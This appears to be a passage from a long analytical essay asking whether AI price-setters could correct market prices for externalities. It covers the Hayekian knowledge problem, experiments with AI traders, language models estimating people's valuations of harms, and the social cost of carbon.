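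Max would value harms by combining scientific models of pollution's effects with surveys and other evidence of how much people mind them. Parson calls the present methods crude but expects Max to do at least as well, since it could copy them. Matching crude methods is a low standard for a system that would charge for millions of actions.

Parson also argues that Max would need fewer forecasts than human planners because it could update prices continuously instead of fixing them for long periods. This is true of traffic, where the harm ends within hours. Continuous updating doesn't help with a pesticide like chlordecone, because the charge set on the day of the sale has to cover centuries of damage. If that charge turns out to be too low, raising it for later sales won't remove the pesticide already in the soil.

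### New products

Pigovian Max allows competition, which Hayek saw as a way to discover new products and methods. For example, the inventor of a folding bicycle can set its price and keep the profit.

But if Max removes rents, it may also remove that profit. A new product has only one seller at first, so its early profits look like those of any other monopoly. If Max takes them, inventors lose much of their reason to invent, but if it doesn't, buyers pay a monopoly price. Parson suggests that Max could reward inventors instead with wages, refunds of their costs, prizes or a premium each time somebody uses their work. Max would then have to estimate what each invention is worth to society, which sales now measure imperfectly.

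Max could encourage small novelties more easily. It could tell producers about unmet demand, or give an unusual design a slightly favourable price and observe the results. It could also count variety as a benefit to people who like having a choice but never buy the unusual design. Parson concedes that Max may not be able to observe demand for goods that nobody sells yet, and expects these experiments to produce modest improvements, more like changes in fashion than new technology.

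Larger advances might require Max or other AI systems to do research themselves. Parson thinks this would add substantially to the job. He also worries that human creators might give up, and that society might lose some of the friction and dissatisfaction that lead people to try new ways of living.

### Should everyone face the same charge?

Max could work out a separate adjustment for every sale or use one average figure for many similar sales. An average is simpler but can be badly wrong for individual sales. If Max charged both farmers $50 a tonne, the average of $10 and $90, the total price for each would be $650. The riverside farmer, who gains $670, would then buy when he shouldn't, and the other, who gains $640, would wrongly decide not to.

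Parson expects that using averages for mass-produced goods from similar factories will do little harm. But separate figures are becoming cheaper to calculate. Stark (2026), in *Tax Policy in a Society of Singularities*, argues that AI and data analysis have greatly reduced the cost of tailoring laws, including tax laws, to individual cases.

Tailored charges could also raise money with unusually little waste. The first driver on the crowded road still gains $3 from the trip after paying the $6 toll. If Max had this information, it could take another $2 in general tax and the driver would still go. A flat $2 tax on all drivers would prevent some trips that were worth making. Max could also reduce inequality by charging poor buyers a little less and paying poor sellers a little more.

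To do any of this, Max would need data on the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept. People would lose the anonymity that markets give them, and Parson thinks the danger goes well beyond privacy, because individual pricing could become a form of tyranny. Max might reasonably charge firms whose managers make their workers miserable, but it could use the same method to charge people for being grumpy or for holding an unpopular religion. Parson warns that the outcome depends heavily on who sets Max's goals.

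As one safeguard, charges could depend on the action but not on the person. The two farmers would still pay different amounts because their fields drain differently, and Max wouldn't need to know anything else about them. This rule would keep most of the gains from accurate pricing, but it would rule out the low-waste tax and the help for poorer buyers, which depend on personal information.

Parson also suggests trying Max on a smaller scale, perhaps only for large companies, for industries that do a lot of harm, or for capital markets. A trial in one industry would show whether Max can estimate harms accurately before it has power over everyone's purchases.

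### Other ways to price harms with AI

Recent research on groups of AI agents uses similar ideas, usually in much smaller and better-defined settings. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2025) gives the mathematics for a planner that prices externalities without seeing anyone's private costs. The planner writes a formula, L, for the whole system's loss. Each agent i chooses an action xᵢ, and its price is −∂L/∂xᵢ, the amount by which one more unit of that action would reduce the loss. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, calculates these prices. Each agent then subtracts its own marginal cost from the price and decides what to do.

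Grassi's simplest example has two agents on an assembly line. Suppose they should produce 10 units together, and L, in dollars, is the square of the shortfall. If they make 4 and 3 units, the shortfall is 3 and the price for one more unit is $6. If another unit would cost the first agent $8, that agent cuts back. The second agent has no costs, so it expands until it makes all 10.

Grassi proves that this process leads to the best outcome for the system if, among other conditions, L is smooth and convex. But the planner has to know the formula for L from the start, whereas the hardest part of Max's job is finding out how much harm an action does. The payments also may not add up to zero, so somebody may have to cover a deficit.

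*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) assumes less knowledge. The system that sets the payments must infer the other agents' preferences from their behaviour, but it can still learn payments that make them take account of the harm they do. It needs a period of exploration to learn them, which in a real economy would mean charging people the wrong prices for a while, as Lange's board would have done.

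Ng and colleagues have AI agents report how much they value each possible outcome. A central rule chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because it takes part. This replaces the planner's estimate of harm with the agents' own reports.

Other designs have no central price setter. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* favours AI agents that bargain on people's behalf. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), language-model agents judge whether their own actions help or harm others, then propose payments based on those judgments. Nobody has to collect everyone's data in one place, but an agent that estimates the harm it does has a reason to understate it.

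## Can AI gather the knowledge that prices carry?

Hayek's knowledge objection covers several separate problems. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, a blog post, describes the knowledge behind prices as dispersed, private, local, often tacit and sometimes ephemeral. Even if everyone shared it honestly, a central AI would face four difficulties:

- Volume: there are too many facts to collect.
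- Speed: the facts change before the centre can act on them.
- Tacit knowledge: people cannot fully explain some of what they know.
- Discovery: some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something.

In June 2023, when GPT-4 was new, the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in Project Syndicate that it was "a very big if" whether AI could do all of the market's data collection and computation. Even if it could, he argued, that would not fully answer Hayek, who was mainly concerned with adapting to change, which means creating information as well as using it. Acemoglu also worried that markets themselves might stop making good use of dispersed knowledge if a large share of humanity relied on the same model.

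By August 2026 the *Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu was more hopeful. In an extract published by INDEP, a network for democratic economic planning, as *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he suggests that AI could make the planned economy realistic for the first time. Ammous attacked Sandbu's line about burying Hayek. In Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the economist Craig Pirrong quotes Sandbu's central claim that AI could predict who wants or can produce what, and at what cost, better than prices can summarise this information.

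### Volume and speed

Large companies have learned to track goods in the sort of detail that Hayek, in 1935, thought out of reach for planners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system generated restocking orders for each store, and central managers decided what every store would sell. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that scheduled dough mixing, baking and free samples at each shop, based on live forecasts of customer numbers.

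Both companies could collect local facts and act on them within hours, without anything like today's AI. But like Amazon, they relied on outside markets for input prices and learned what customers wanted from their purchases.

Pirrong replies that even a vast data set holds only a tiny part of the information an economy runs on. One of his examples of what is missing is how much a person prefers free time to extra goods, which may change from day to day. He also thinks AI cannot keep up with changes, such as a machine breaking or somebody finding a better way to use it, because it is "bound by history", meaning the data it was trained on.

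The argument about history works only against a model that relies on its training data, which can't show which machine broke this morning. But a price setter could read the machine's sensors and the shop's tills, and current AI agents routinely look up fresh data before they act. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decision-makers keep an advantage when milliseconds matter, as in some financial trading, and perhaps also in turbulent periods. Few prices need to change within milliseconds, though. A road toll that changes every five minutes would be fast enough for traffic.

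Pirrong's example of free time is harder to answer, because no sensor can measure how much somebody wants an afternoon off. An AI that ordered quantities would need this information to decide how long each person should work, but one that set wages would not, because people could choose their own hours and the AI would record how many they offered.

### Tacit knowledge

AI can learn some skills by observing people use them, even when those people cannot explain what they do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the examples of self-driving cars, which learn from data collected by whole fleets, and workplace systems that pick up experts' habits from transcripts of their work. If a model can copy a skill, a company can store it centrally and use it anywhere at almost no extra cost.

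Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* replies with the example of a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how differently he behaves than in past meetings, but she could not list these cues. The essay concedes that driving once looked like this kind of skill. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example. But the essay argues that interpreting another person's intentions, as the bank manager does, is a different kind of task from steering a car.

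That distinction may not matter much for planning. A bank that wants to know whether a loan will be repaid needs a good prediction, and a system can make one without understanding the customer as the manager does. The essay's other argument is a bigger problem for a planner. Somebody has to decide what to record, and a model cannot learn from what goes unrecorded. A data set with a transcript and the loan's outcome may leave out the handshake or the pauses. Cameras and microphones would capture more of the meeting, but they would also intrude on privacy.

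Rare situations are difficult for a similar reason. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that models do worse on cases with few past examples and on people with very unusual tastes, though they expect this human advantage to shrink. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* gives the example of Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. Her uncle is the local mechanic and would give her a discount, so the best car for her depends partly on that. A planner allocating cars would have to find this out, but if Sarah chooses her own car at a posted price, she can take the discount into account without telling anyone.

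### Who should decide once local knowledge can move?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a mathematical model of how AI changes the case for local control. It concerns ownership within a business, so it models Hayek's argument on a small scale. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers.

The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings using the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join the business. The managers cannot team up without headquarters.

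Under this rule, a manager's reward for a little more effort has three parts. The manager gets one-third of what the effort adds when all three work together, one-sixth of what it adds when the manager works only with headquarters, and half of what it adds when the manager works alone. Two numbers determine which form of ownership gives the manager more reason to make the effort:

- λ (lambda) measures the gain from coordination. It is the number of times more valuable extra effort becomes when both cafés are run together instead of just one, and it is at least 1.
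- α (alpha) measures local independence. It is the value of a manager's extra effort when working alone with one café, as a fraction of its value when working with headquarters and that café. It lies between 0 and 1.

If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager working alone has no café and earns nothing from the effort. But headquarters brings both cafés to its partnership with the manager, which multiplies the one-sixth part by λ. If each manager owns a café, that part has no multiplier, but the manager keeps the half that comes from working alone. The manager has more reason to make an effort under central ownership when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

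Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés. Central ownership therefore produces more in total if λ exceeds 1 + 3α (Proposition 1). It may also produce more when λ is lower, if the extra effort from headquarters matters enough.

If a manager's extra effort is worth $12 with headquarters and one café, and $6 alone, then α is 0.5 and the threshold for λ is 2.5. The table leaves out the one-third part, which is the same whoever owns the cafés.

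| Who owns the cafés? | Manager's reward for the effort |
|---|---|
| The managers | $12/6 + $6/2 = $5 |
| Headquarters, λ = 2 | $24/6 = $4 |
| Headquarters, λ = 3 | $36/6 = $6 |
| Headquarters, any λ, if local knowledge cannot move | $12/6 = $2 |

The last row illustrates Proposition 2. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which the manager cannot pass on. When headquarters works with only one manager, owning the other café adds nothing, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. The multiplier no longer applies, so the manager's reward is $2 under central ownership and $5 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentive to make an effort either way. Local ownership is therefore better however large the gains from coordination would have been, as Hayek concluded.

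If AI can record the local knowledge and transfer it to headquarters, the condition in Proposition 1 applies again. Central ownership is then possible, but not necessarily better. With λ = 2, the manager in the example still has more reason to make an effort as an owner.

A larger version of the model limits how much information headquarters can process. With N similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, central ownership does better if λ exceeds (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For 100 cafés and α = 0.5, this threshold is about 15 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés and about 1.5 if it can handle all 100. AI that increases K could therefore lower the threshold substantially, even if it learned nothing new about any single café.

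In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. He notes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many of the local decisions. With AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but think headquarters will still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot. In the model, the outcome depends on λ and α, which nobody in this exchange has measured, so the question remains open.

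Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite evidence that firms have been getting larger. The four biggest companies' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. But most of that growth came before modern AI, and a bigger Walmart still buys from suppliers and sells to customers at market prices. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence* argues instead that AI doesn't make central planning viable even within a firm. That is hard to reconcile with Walmart's success at planning what its own stores sell. Goldfarb's doubt that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism seems more justified.

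### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the café model, a manager already has the local knowledge and could hand it over. Economists in Hayek's tradition say this leaves out the most important kind of knowledge. Boettke and Candela argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that better computing cannot replace competition as a way of finding things out. They were answering people like Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible.

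Boettke and Candela, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), write that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and static conditions has solved the problem "by hypothesis" and has also assumed away growth, which comes from change. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère apply the point to prices. They argue that exchange produces prices and that the knowledge in them would never exist without bargaining, so a planner would be wrong to think of prices as data to feed into a computer.

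Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. An AI with more of the same surveys would only have been more confident in the wrong answer. Live sensors would not have helped either, since nobody could yet buy a Walkman and many people did not know they wanted one.

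Producing the missing knowledge required a trial, and an AI can run trials. It could make a few thousand units of an odd product, put them on the market and see how well they sell. The discovery argument therefore works only against an AI that predicts from existing data without running experiments.

Martinelli argues that an AI planner still could not do what entrepreneurs do. He distinguishes three kinds of agent. A speed camera is active, because it responds to its surroundings in a fixed way. A chess computer is reactive, because it can choose how to pursue a goal that somebody has given it. People are proactive, because they can set themselves new goals. In his account, the proactive behaviour of entrepreneurs drives the market. A planned economy has no place for entrepreneurs, and AI could not replace them because it is only reactive.

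This argument depends on Martinelli's claim, made in a footnote, that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. The progress of AI gives little reason to accept that claim. It is also unclear whether a planner would need AI with a will of its own. An agent told to make a profit and left free to choose what to sell already does much of an entrepreneur's job. In 2025 Anthropic let a model run a small online shop, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that it lost money and made some comically bad choices. But that model is now well behind the best ones, and having bad judgment is different from being unable to choose a goal.

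Rivalry is a better reason to doubt that a central AI could replace entrepreneurs. If one system controls all the capital, an idea it rates poorly never gets tried. Morita had to win over only one company, and if Sony had refused, another firm could have tried the idea. A central AI could set aside money for ideas it expects to fail, but it would still choose which ones. The alternative is to give many AI agents separate budgets and let them disagree, which would bring back something close to a market.

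### Would a planning AI destroy its own data?

Sandbu's AI would learn what people want by analyzing huge numbers of recorded prices and purchases. Pirrong objects that if the AI decides who gets what, "those transactions will never occur", so it would lose the information it depends on.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, points out that sensors can record how people use things but not the opportunity cost, which is what the next-best use would have been worth. If a crane is working at a shipyard, a sensor can measure how much it lifts, but even a better sensor couldn't show what a bridge builder would have paid to have the crane that day, because in an economy without bidding the builder never made an offer.

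The preprint also argues that large AI models only compress patterns from past market data and cannot produce forward-looking knowledge. That is a fair criticism of a model that isn't updated after training, but an agent that runs trials creates new data. The preprint's study of 127 AI companies examines why some survive and others fail, so it provides little evidence about whether AI could plan an economy.

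The loss of transactions does the most damage to an AI that dictates how much to produce. It could start with good data from the old market, but that data would soon be out of date. An AI that sets every price would keep more of its information, because people would still choose what to buy. Suppose it rents out similar cranes at $800 a day and three builders want one. If it raises the price to $900 and only two still do, it learns that the third values a crane at between $800 and $900 a day. According to the preprint, sensors miss this sort of fact.

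Each price experiment charges somebody a price that may be wrong, and an AI can't learn much about a machine built to order for one factory because it has too few buyers. But an AI could run millions of small experiments and combine the results, while Lange's board could change its prices only occasionally. This supports Dapprich and Greenwood's argument in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* against the Austrian view that advances in computing make no difference to the prospects for planning.

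### Can AI traders learn from prices?

Prices carry knowledge only if traders can work out what other people's trades reveal. AI agents may soon do much of the buying and selling, so their ability to do this matters for every version of the price setter that relies on markets. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested that ability.

In each of his markets, three AI agents took turns trading a security that paid 1 if a company's profits passed a target and 0 if they did not. Its price was therefore an estimate of the probability that profits would pass the target. The outcome depended on whether sales were strong in countries A, B and C, with an even chance in each. Each agent had private information about some of the countries, and together the three always knew enough to determine the outcome.

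In the easiest version, the company hits its target if sales are strong in at least two of three countries, and each agent knows about one country. Sales are strong in all three. The agent that knows about A trades first. Since A is strong, the chance that at least one of the other two is also strong is three in four, so the agent should move the price to 0.75. If A had been weak, it would have moved the price to 0.25. The agent that knows about B can therefore tell from the price that A is strong. Since B is strong too, it can raise the price to 1.

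The hardest version is a form of a well-known logic puzzle. Each agent knows about two of the countries but not the third: the first knows B and C, the second A and C, and the third A and B. The company hits its target only if exactly two countries are strong. All three are, so the right answer is no. The reasoning should go like this:

1. The first agent sees that B and C are strong but doesn't know about A, so it sets the price at 0.5.
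2. The second agent sees that A and C are strong but doesn't know about B, so it leaves the price at 0.5.
3. The third agent sees that A and B are strong and has to work out C. If C were weak, the second agent could have inferred from the first price that B was strong, and would have raised the price to 1. It didn't, so C must be strong and the price should fall to 0.

The third agent has to learn from a price that did not move. In theory, fully rational traders should reach the right answer in all four versions of the market.

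Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, then another 576 in April with three frontier models of the time (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table's last two columns give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price.

| Version | Median probability on the right answer, January | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|---|
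| Easy | Almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the frontier models did not find the right answer more often, but they made fewer confident mistakes. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of these markets ended close to the wrong answer and 37.6% ended near 0.5. With the April models, 10.4% ended close to the wrong answer and 66.0% ended near 0.5. A trader loses less money by staying near 0.5, but a price there is no more informative than a coin toss.

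Stronger models have come out since April and may do better. People also have trouble with this kind of reasoning. Galanis notes that most human subjects in related experiments manage no more than two steps. A market of AI agents might therefore carry knowledge about as well as a human one, at least in simple cases.

The results could be read as support for a central system, assuming the agents would give it their information. A computer that received all of it could answer the question at once, without any reasoning about prices. But when Galanis allowed the agents to post public comments, the markets became no more accurate. The agents often kept their information to themselves, and their public messages averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes.

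The experiment also gave the agents their facts in advance and told them how those facts determined the answer. It tested whether AI traders can combine existing knowledge, but did not cover tacit skills or new products.

### What if the AI only adds corrections?

The critics of planning mostly allow for a system that corrects market prices. Martinelli says that his argument does not count against partial state intervention in a market. In Conversable Economist's summary of the Hayekian view, governments can still have specific roles such as reducing pollution.

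If trade continues, the builder can still bid for the crane, Sarah can still use what she knows about her uncle, and the next Morita can still launch a product that survey respondents say they don't want. The AI doesn't need to gather this knowledge, but it needs market prices to stay informative, so Galanis's results are a mild warning. If AI agents come to dominate a complicated market and their prices settle at uninformative levels, adding an accurate charge for pollution will not make those prices informative.

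The AI would still need knowledge about harm, and gathering it raises the same four difficulties. Volume and speed are the easiest, because sensors can measure traffic, noise and the nitrogen in a river. Discovery is harder, because people may find new ways to do less damage. For example, the riverside farmer would gain $670 from a tonne of fertiliser but faces a price of $600 plus a $90 charge. If she finds that a strip of grass along the bank halves the run-off, at a cost of $10 per tonne of fertiliser, the right charge falls to $45. Her total cost is then $655, and the purchase becomes worth making.

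She will plant the grass only if doing so lowers her charge. If the AI sets charges from a map of which fields lie beside rivers, she would still pay $90, and her discovery would save her nothing. The AI would have to measure the run-off itself, or let farmers prove that they have reduced it. Otherwise it would discourage the local experiments that Hayek valued.

New harms are even harder to discover. A company that launches a bad product soon finds out, because customers stop buying it. But a new pesticide that poisons a fishing ground can keep selling, because the people it harms are not the ones who buy it. An AI could help by looking for early signs of damage, but it couldn't rely on the market to reveal them.

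An AI computing social prices would also need to know how much people mind a harm. Pirrong objected that a planning AI would end the transactions it learns from. For most harms to outsiders, there were never any transactions. The people downstream have never sold the farmer the right to pollute their river, so no record shows what price they would have accepted.

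## How would the system value harms that nobody trades?

A price setter that only corrects market prices still has to put a money value on quiet streets, clean rivers and a stable climate. Hayek's case for leaving prices to the market gives no guidance here, because no market supplies those values.

A social price has two parts:

social price = physical effect of the action × value of each unit of that effect

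For the extra car on the crowded road, this was 20 minutes of delay times $0.30 a minute. Suppose 3 kilograms of nitrogen from the riverside farmer's tonne of fertiliser reach the river, and each kilogram does $30 of harm. That gives the $90 charge. On the flat field, only a third of a kilogram reaches a stream, so the charge is $10.

AI should help more with estimating the physical effect than with valuing it. Parson expects Max to improve on present methods most by combining the science that links an action to its consequences. This is plausible because the AI can correct a model of run-off when a sensor in the river shows that it was wrong, whereas no instrument can show that $30 was the wrong value for a kilogram.

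Better science alone may therefore do little to narrow the range of possible prices. Suppose scientists know the 3 kilograms to within 10%, while reasonable estimates of the harm per kilogram run from $15 to $60. The charge could then range from about $40 to $198. Even if an AI measured the run-off perfectly, the range would still be $45 to $180.

### How economists estimate values now

One method uses house prices. If two houses differ only in traffic noise and the quieter one sells for $20,000 more, the buyer has in effect paid $20,000 for quiet. The noisy street may also be closer to shops or have worse schools, so economists have to separate these effects statistically. People who don't mind noise are also more likely to buy the noisy house, so the price gap may understate the harm to people who do. The method also misses any harm that buyers don't know about, so house prices beside a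 poisoned fishing ground won't fall until people learn about the poison.

A second method uses wages to value the risk of death. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year in return for $1,000 more pay. Ten thousand such workers together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists then put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, point out that dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways researchers don't observe, that the people who take them have unusual preferences, and that most people are bad at judging small changes in risk.

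Many harms have no related market, so economists ask people directly. In a 2023 survey by Vossler and colleagues, households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on imaginary policies that would improve water quality and raise their taxes for five years. Varying the tax shows roughly where people switch from yes to no.

The size of the area made almost no difference to the answers, a well-known weakness of such surveys. On average, households would pay $316 a year to improve their own watershed (the land that drains into a river) by one level on a six-level scale, and $300 for the same improvement across the whole study region, which contains their home and is roughly 25 times larger than a local watershed. A price setter that divided each figure by the area cleaned up would get very different values per square mile. People did respond to water quality, and would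 pay more than twice as much for a stricter minimum standard as for a looser one.

Results also depend on whether people downstream are asked what they would pay for a cleaner river or what payment they would accept to live with a dirtier one. The payment they would accept is usually much larger, partly because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. Choosing between the questions means deciding whether the farmers have a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean water. People may also exaggerate if they expect their answers to affect a charge.

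### Can a language model answer for the people affected?

Good surveys are slow and expensive, and a price setter would need values for thousands of harms. Several recent studies have tested whether language models could supply those values.

The most encouraging result comes from Abdel Haq and colleagues. They wrote 28 life stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices. The model made its choices before the human results were published, so it could not have memorised them.

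Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time. The model's prediction matched a randomly chosen person's choice about two-thirds of the time, so it predicted that choice better than another person's choice did. This is partly because people are inconsistent, making the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again weeks later.

Predicting people's choices is easier than getting the money values right. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its answers put the value of extra years of life, relative to income, about 45% above the human value. When it reasoned first, the value was more than twice the human one, even though reasoning made its predictions of choices slightly more accurate. Adding each respondent's age, family and attitudes to the prompt did not meaningfully help.

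*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tested models on a problem much closer to a price setter's. Alexander and Kling gave the water-quality survey to six models and asked each to advise a household of four on how to vote. They varied the policy, the household's income and the tax, and collected 16,200 votes. Since nobody knows the true value of cleaner water, they checked whether the answers made sense. For example, support should fall as the tax rises, and a policy that delivers more should be worth at least as much as one that delivers less.

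The older models often failed the checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time in the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons they gave the whole region a lower value than the local watershed inside it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check that the researchers could score, but their values were far above the human ones. The table shows estimates of what a household earning $75,000 should pay each year for a one-level improvement.

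| Area improved | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household's own watershed | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
| A watershed of the same size elsewhere | $165 | $462 | $925 |
| The whole region | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |

Across all the policies, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human figures and Terra's about six times. This doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because they were giving advice rather than predicting votes, and unlike the people, they valued a one-level improvement more highly across the whole region than in one part of it. But a price setter would have to choose between human answers that barely respond to the size of the area and model answers that are several times larger, with no third measurement to decide between them. Alexander and Kling point out that the tests check only whether answers are coherent, so answers that pass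 can still be incorrect.

Small changes in the prompt can also move the values. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms on behalf of a traveller. Some smaller models picked the first room or appeared to prefer paying more. The larger models generally put higher values on features such as a harbour view than human guests had. Their values rose if the prompt described a business traveller or past expensive choices, and fell if it described a student or past cheap ones. This is sensible for a travel agent, but if a model set charges, whoever described the typical resident in the prompt would have some control over them.

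Models don't always err in the same direction, so a correction factor is unlikely to solve the problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's values for storage and memory were only 64–90% of the human ones. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), earlier work found that untuned GPT models often got even the sign wrong, and that training them on human choices about the same type of product fixed the sign and the rough size. Somebody therefore still has to survey people, but models may be a good way to extend the results to similar cases.

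Models also have trouble reproducing differences between groups, which matter when a harm falls on one town. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* used eight models to simulate about 70,000 people in 74 countries. The models matched individuals modestly well but reproduced differences between countries poorly. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with a survey of social values in four countries and found that a random sample of two people was usually more reliable than the models.

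Finally, a model may have values that nobody chose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred from GPT-4o's choices that the model valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. If a price setter used such a model to value deaths from pollution, these values would affect its charges unless somebody found and removed them.

### The social cost of carbon

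The most ambitious attempt to calculate a social price is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used such figures since 2008. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates them in four steps:

1. Project the world's population, income and emissions over the next few centuries.
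2. Use a climate model to work out how much one extra tonne would change temperatures.
3. Convert the change into money, using three separate models of damage to things like health, farming and coastal property.
4. Discount future damage, which means giving it less weight the later it occurs, and add it all up.

The last step makes a big difference because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. At a constant discount rate of 2.5% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $85 today. At 1.5%, it counts as $226. EPA's rates change over time, but the effect is similar. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the results in 2020 dollars, labelled by their starting rates:

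| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

EPA acknowledges that leaving out a type of damage is the same as valuing it at zero, and that its figures are therefore probably too low. Some later estimates are much higher. A 2024 working paper by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put the figure at $1,056. Most earlier studies had compared hot and cool years within each country. Bilal and Känzig looked at changes in global temperature, which are more closely linked to extreme weather, and found much larger effects on economic output. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) estimates that allowing for different warming in different seasons adds about 16% to projected damage to growth by mid-century.

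The table shows how much the estimate changes when one choice changes, to help separate disagreement about science from disagreement about ethics.

| Choice | Largest estimate ÷ smallest | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Which of EPA's three damage models to use | Less than 1.2 | Science |
| Local or global temperatures as evidence of damage (EPA's $190 against $1,056) | More than 5 | Science |
| A discount rate of 2.5% or 1.5% | 2.8 | Mostly ethics |
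| Damage in the US only, or worldwide | About 7 | Ethics |

Bilal and Känzig's result suggests that the science is less settled than EPA's own range would indicate, and that less of the disagreement is about ethics. EPA's three damage models may give similar results partly because they rely on similar kinds of evidence. An AI could help a lot by testing many more methods and finding out why their results differ.

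Discounting combines facts and ethics. If people in 2150 will be richer than we are, an extra dollar will probably matter less to them, and an AI could improve the forecast of how rich they will be. The EPA also based its starting discount rates on evidence from market interest rates, which reflect how people alive today trade off their own present and future spending. Whether market rates should also determine how much the present generation cares about people not yet born is an ethical question, as is whether an American agency should count flood damage in Bangladesh.

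Successive US administrations have answered these questions differently. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to reconsider using the social cost of carbon. Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) notes that members of Congress also disagreed about it. Some doubted the method, and others thought the estimates were too low. That May, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies that the government no longer had a standard figure (Clark, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, 2025). The guidance told agencies to consider emissions only as far as the law requires, generally count only damage within the US, and avoid putting a money value on the damage in nearly all cases.

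The federal government has since withdrawn much of the regulation that the figures supported. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that in February 2026 the agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In September, Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) reported that the standards for fossil-fuel power stations were expected to be rescinded too. But California still uses a carbon value in its transport appraisals, and Pope's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026) reports that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to the social cost of carbon.

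Clark's reason for avoiding a money value is that economic growth, future technology and the discount rate, among other things, are too uncertain. They are indeed very uncertain. But an agency that compares costs and benefits in dollars and leaves out the damage from emissions in practice values that damage at zero, and uncertainty alone doesn't make zero a better estimate than $190.

### Choosing a limit instead

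In *Cost and Choice* (1969), the economist James Buchanan argued that the cost of a choice is the value the chooser places on whatever they give up. This value, he thought, exists only in the chooser's mind, and nobody else can observe it. A Pigouvian tax requires an official to measure costs that fall on other people, which on his view the official could not do even with better data.

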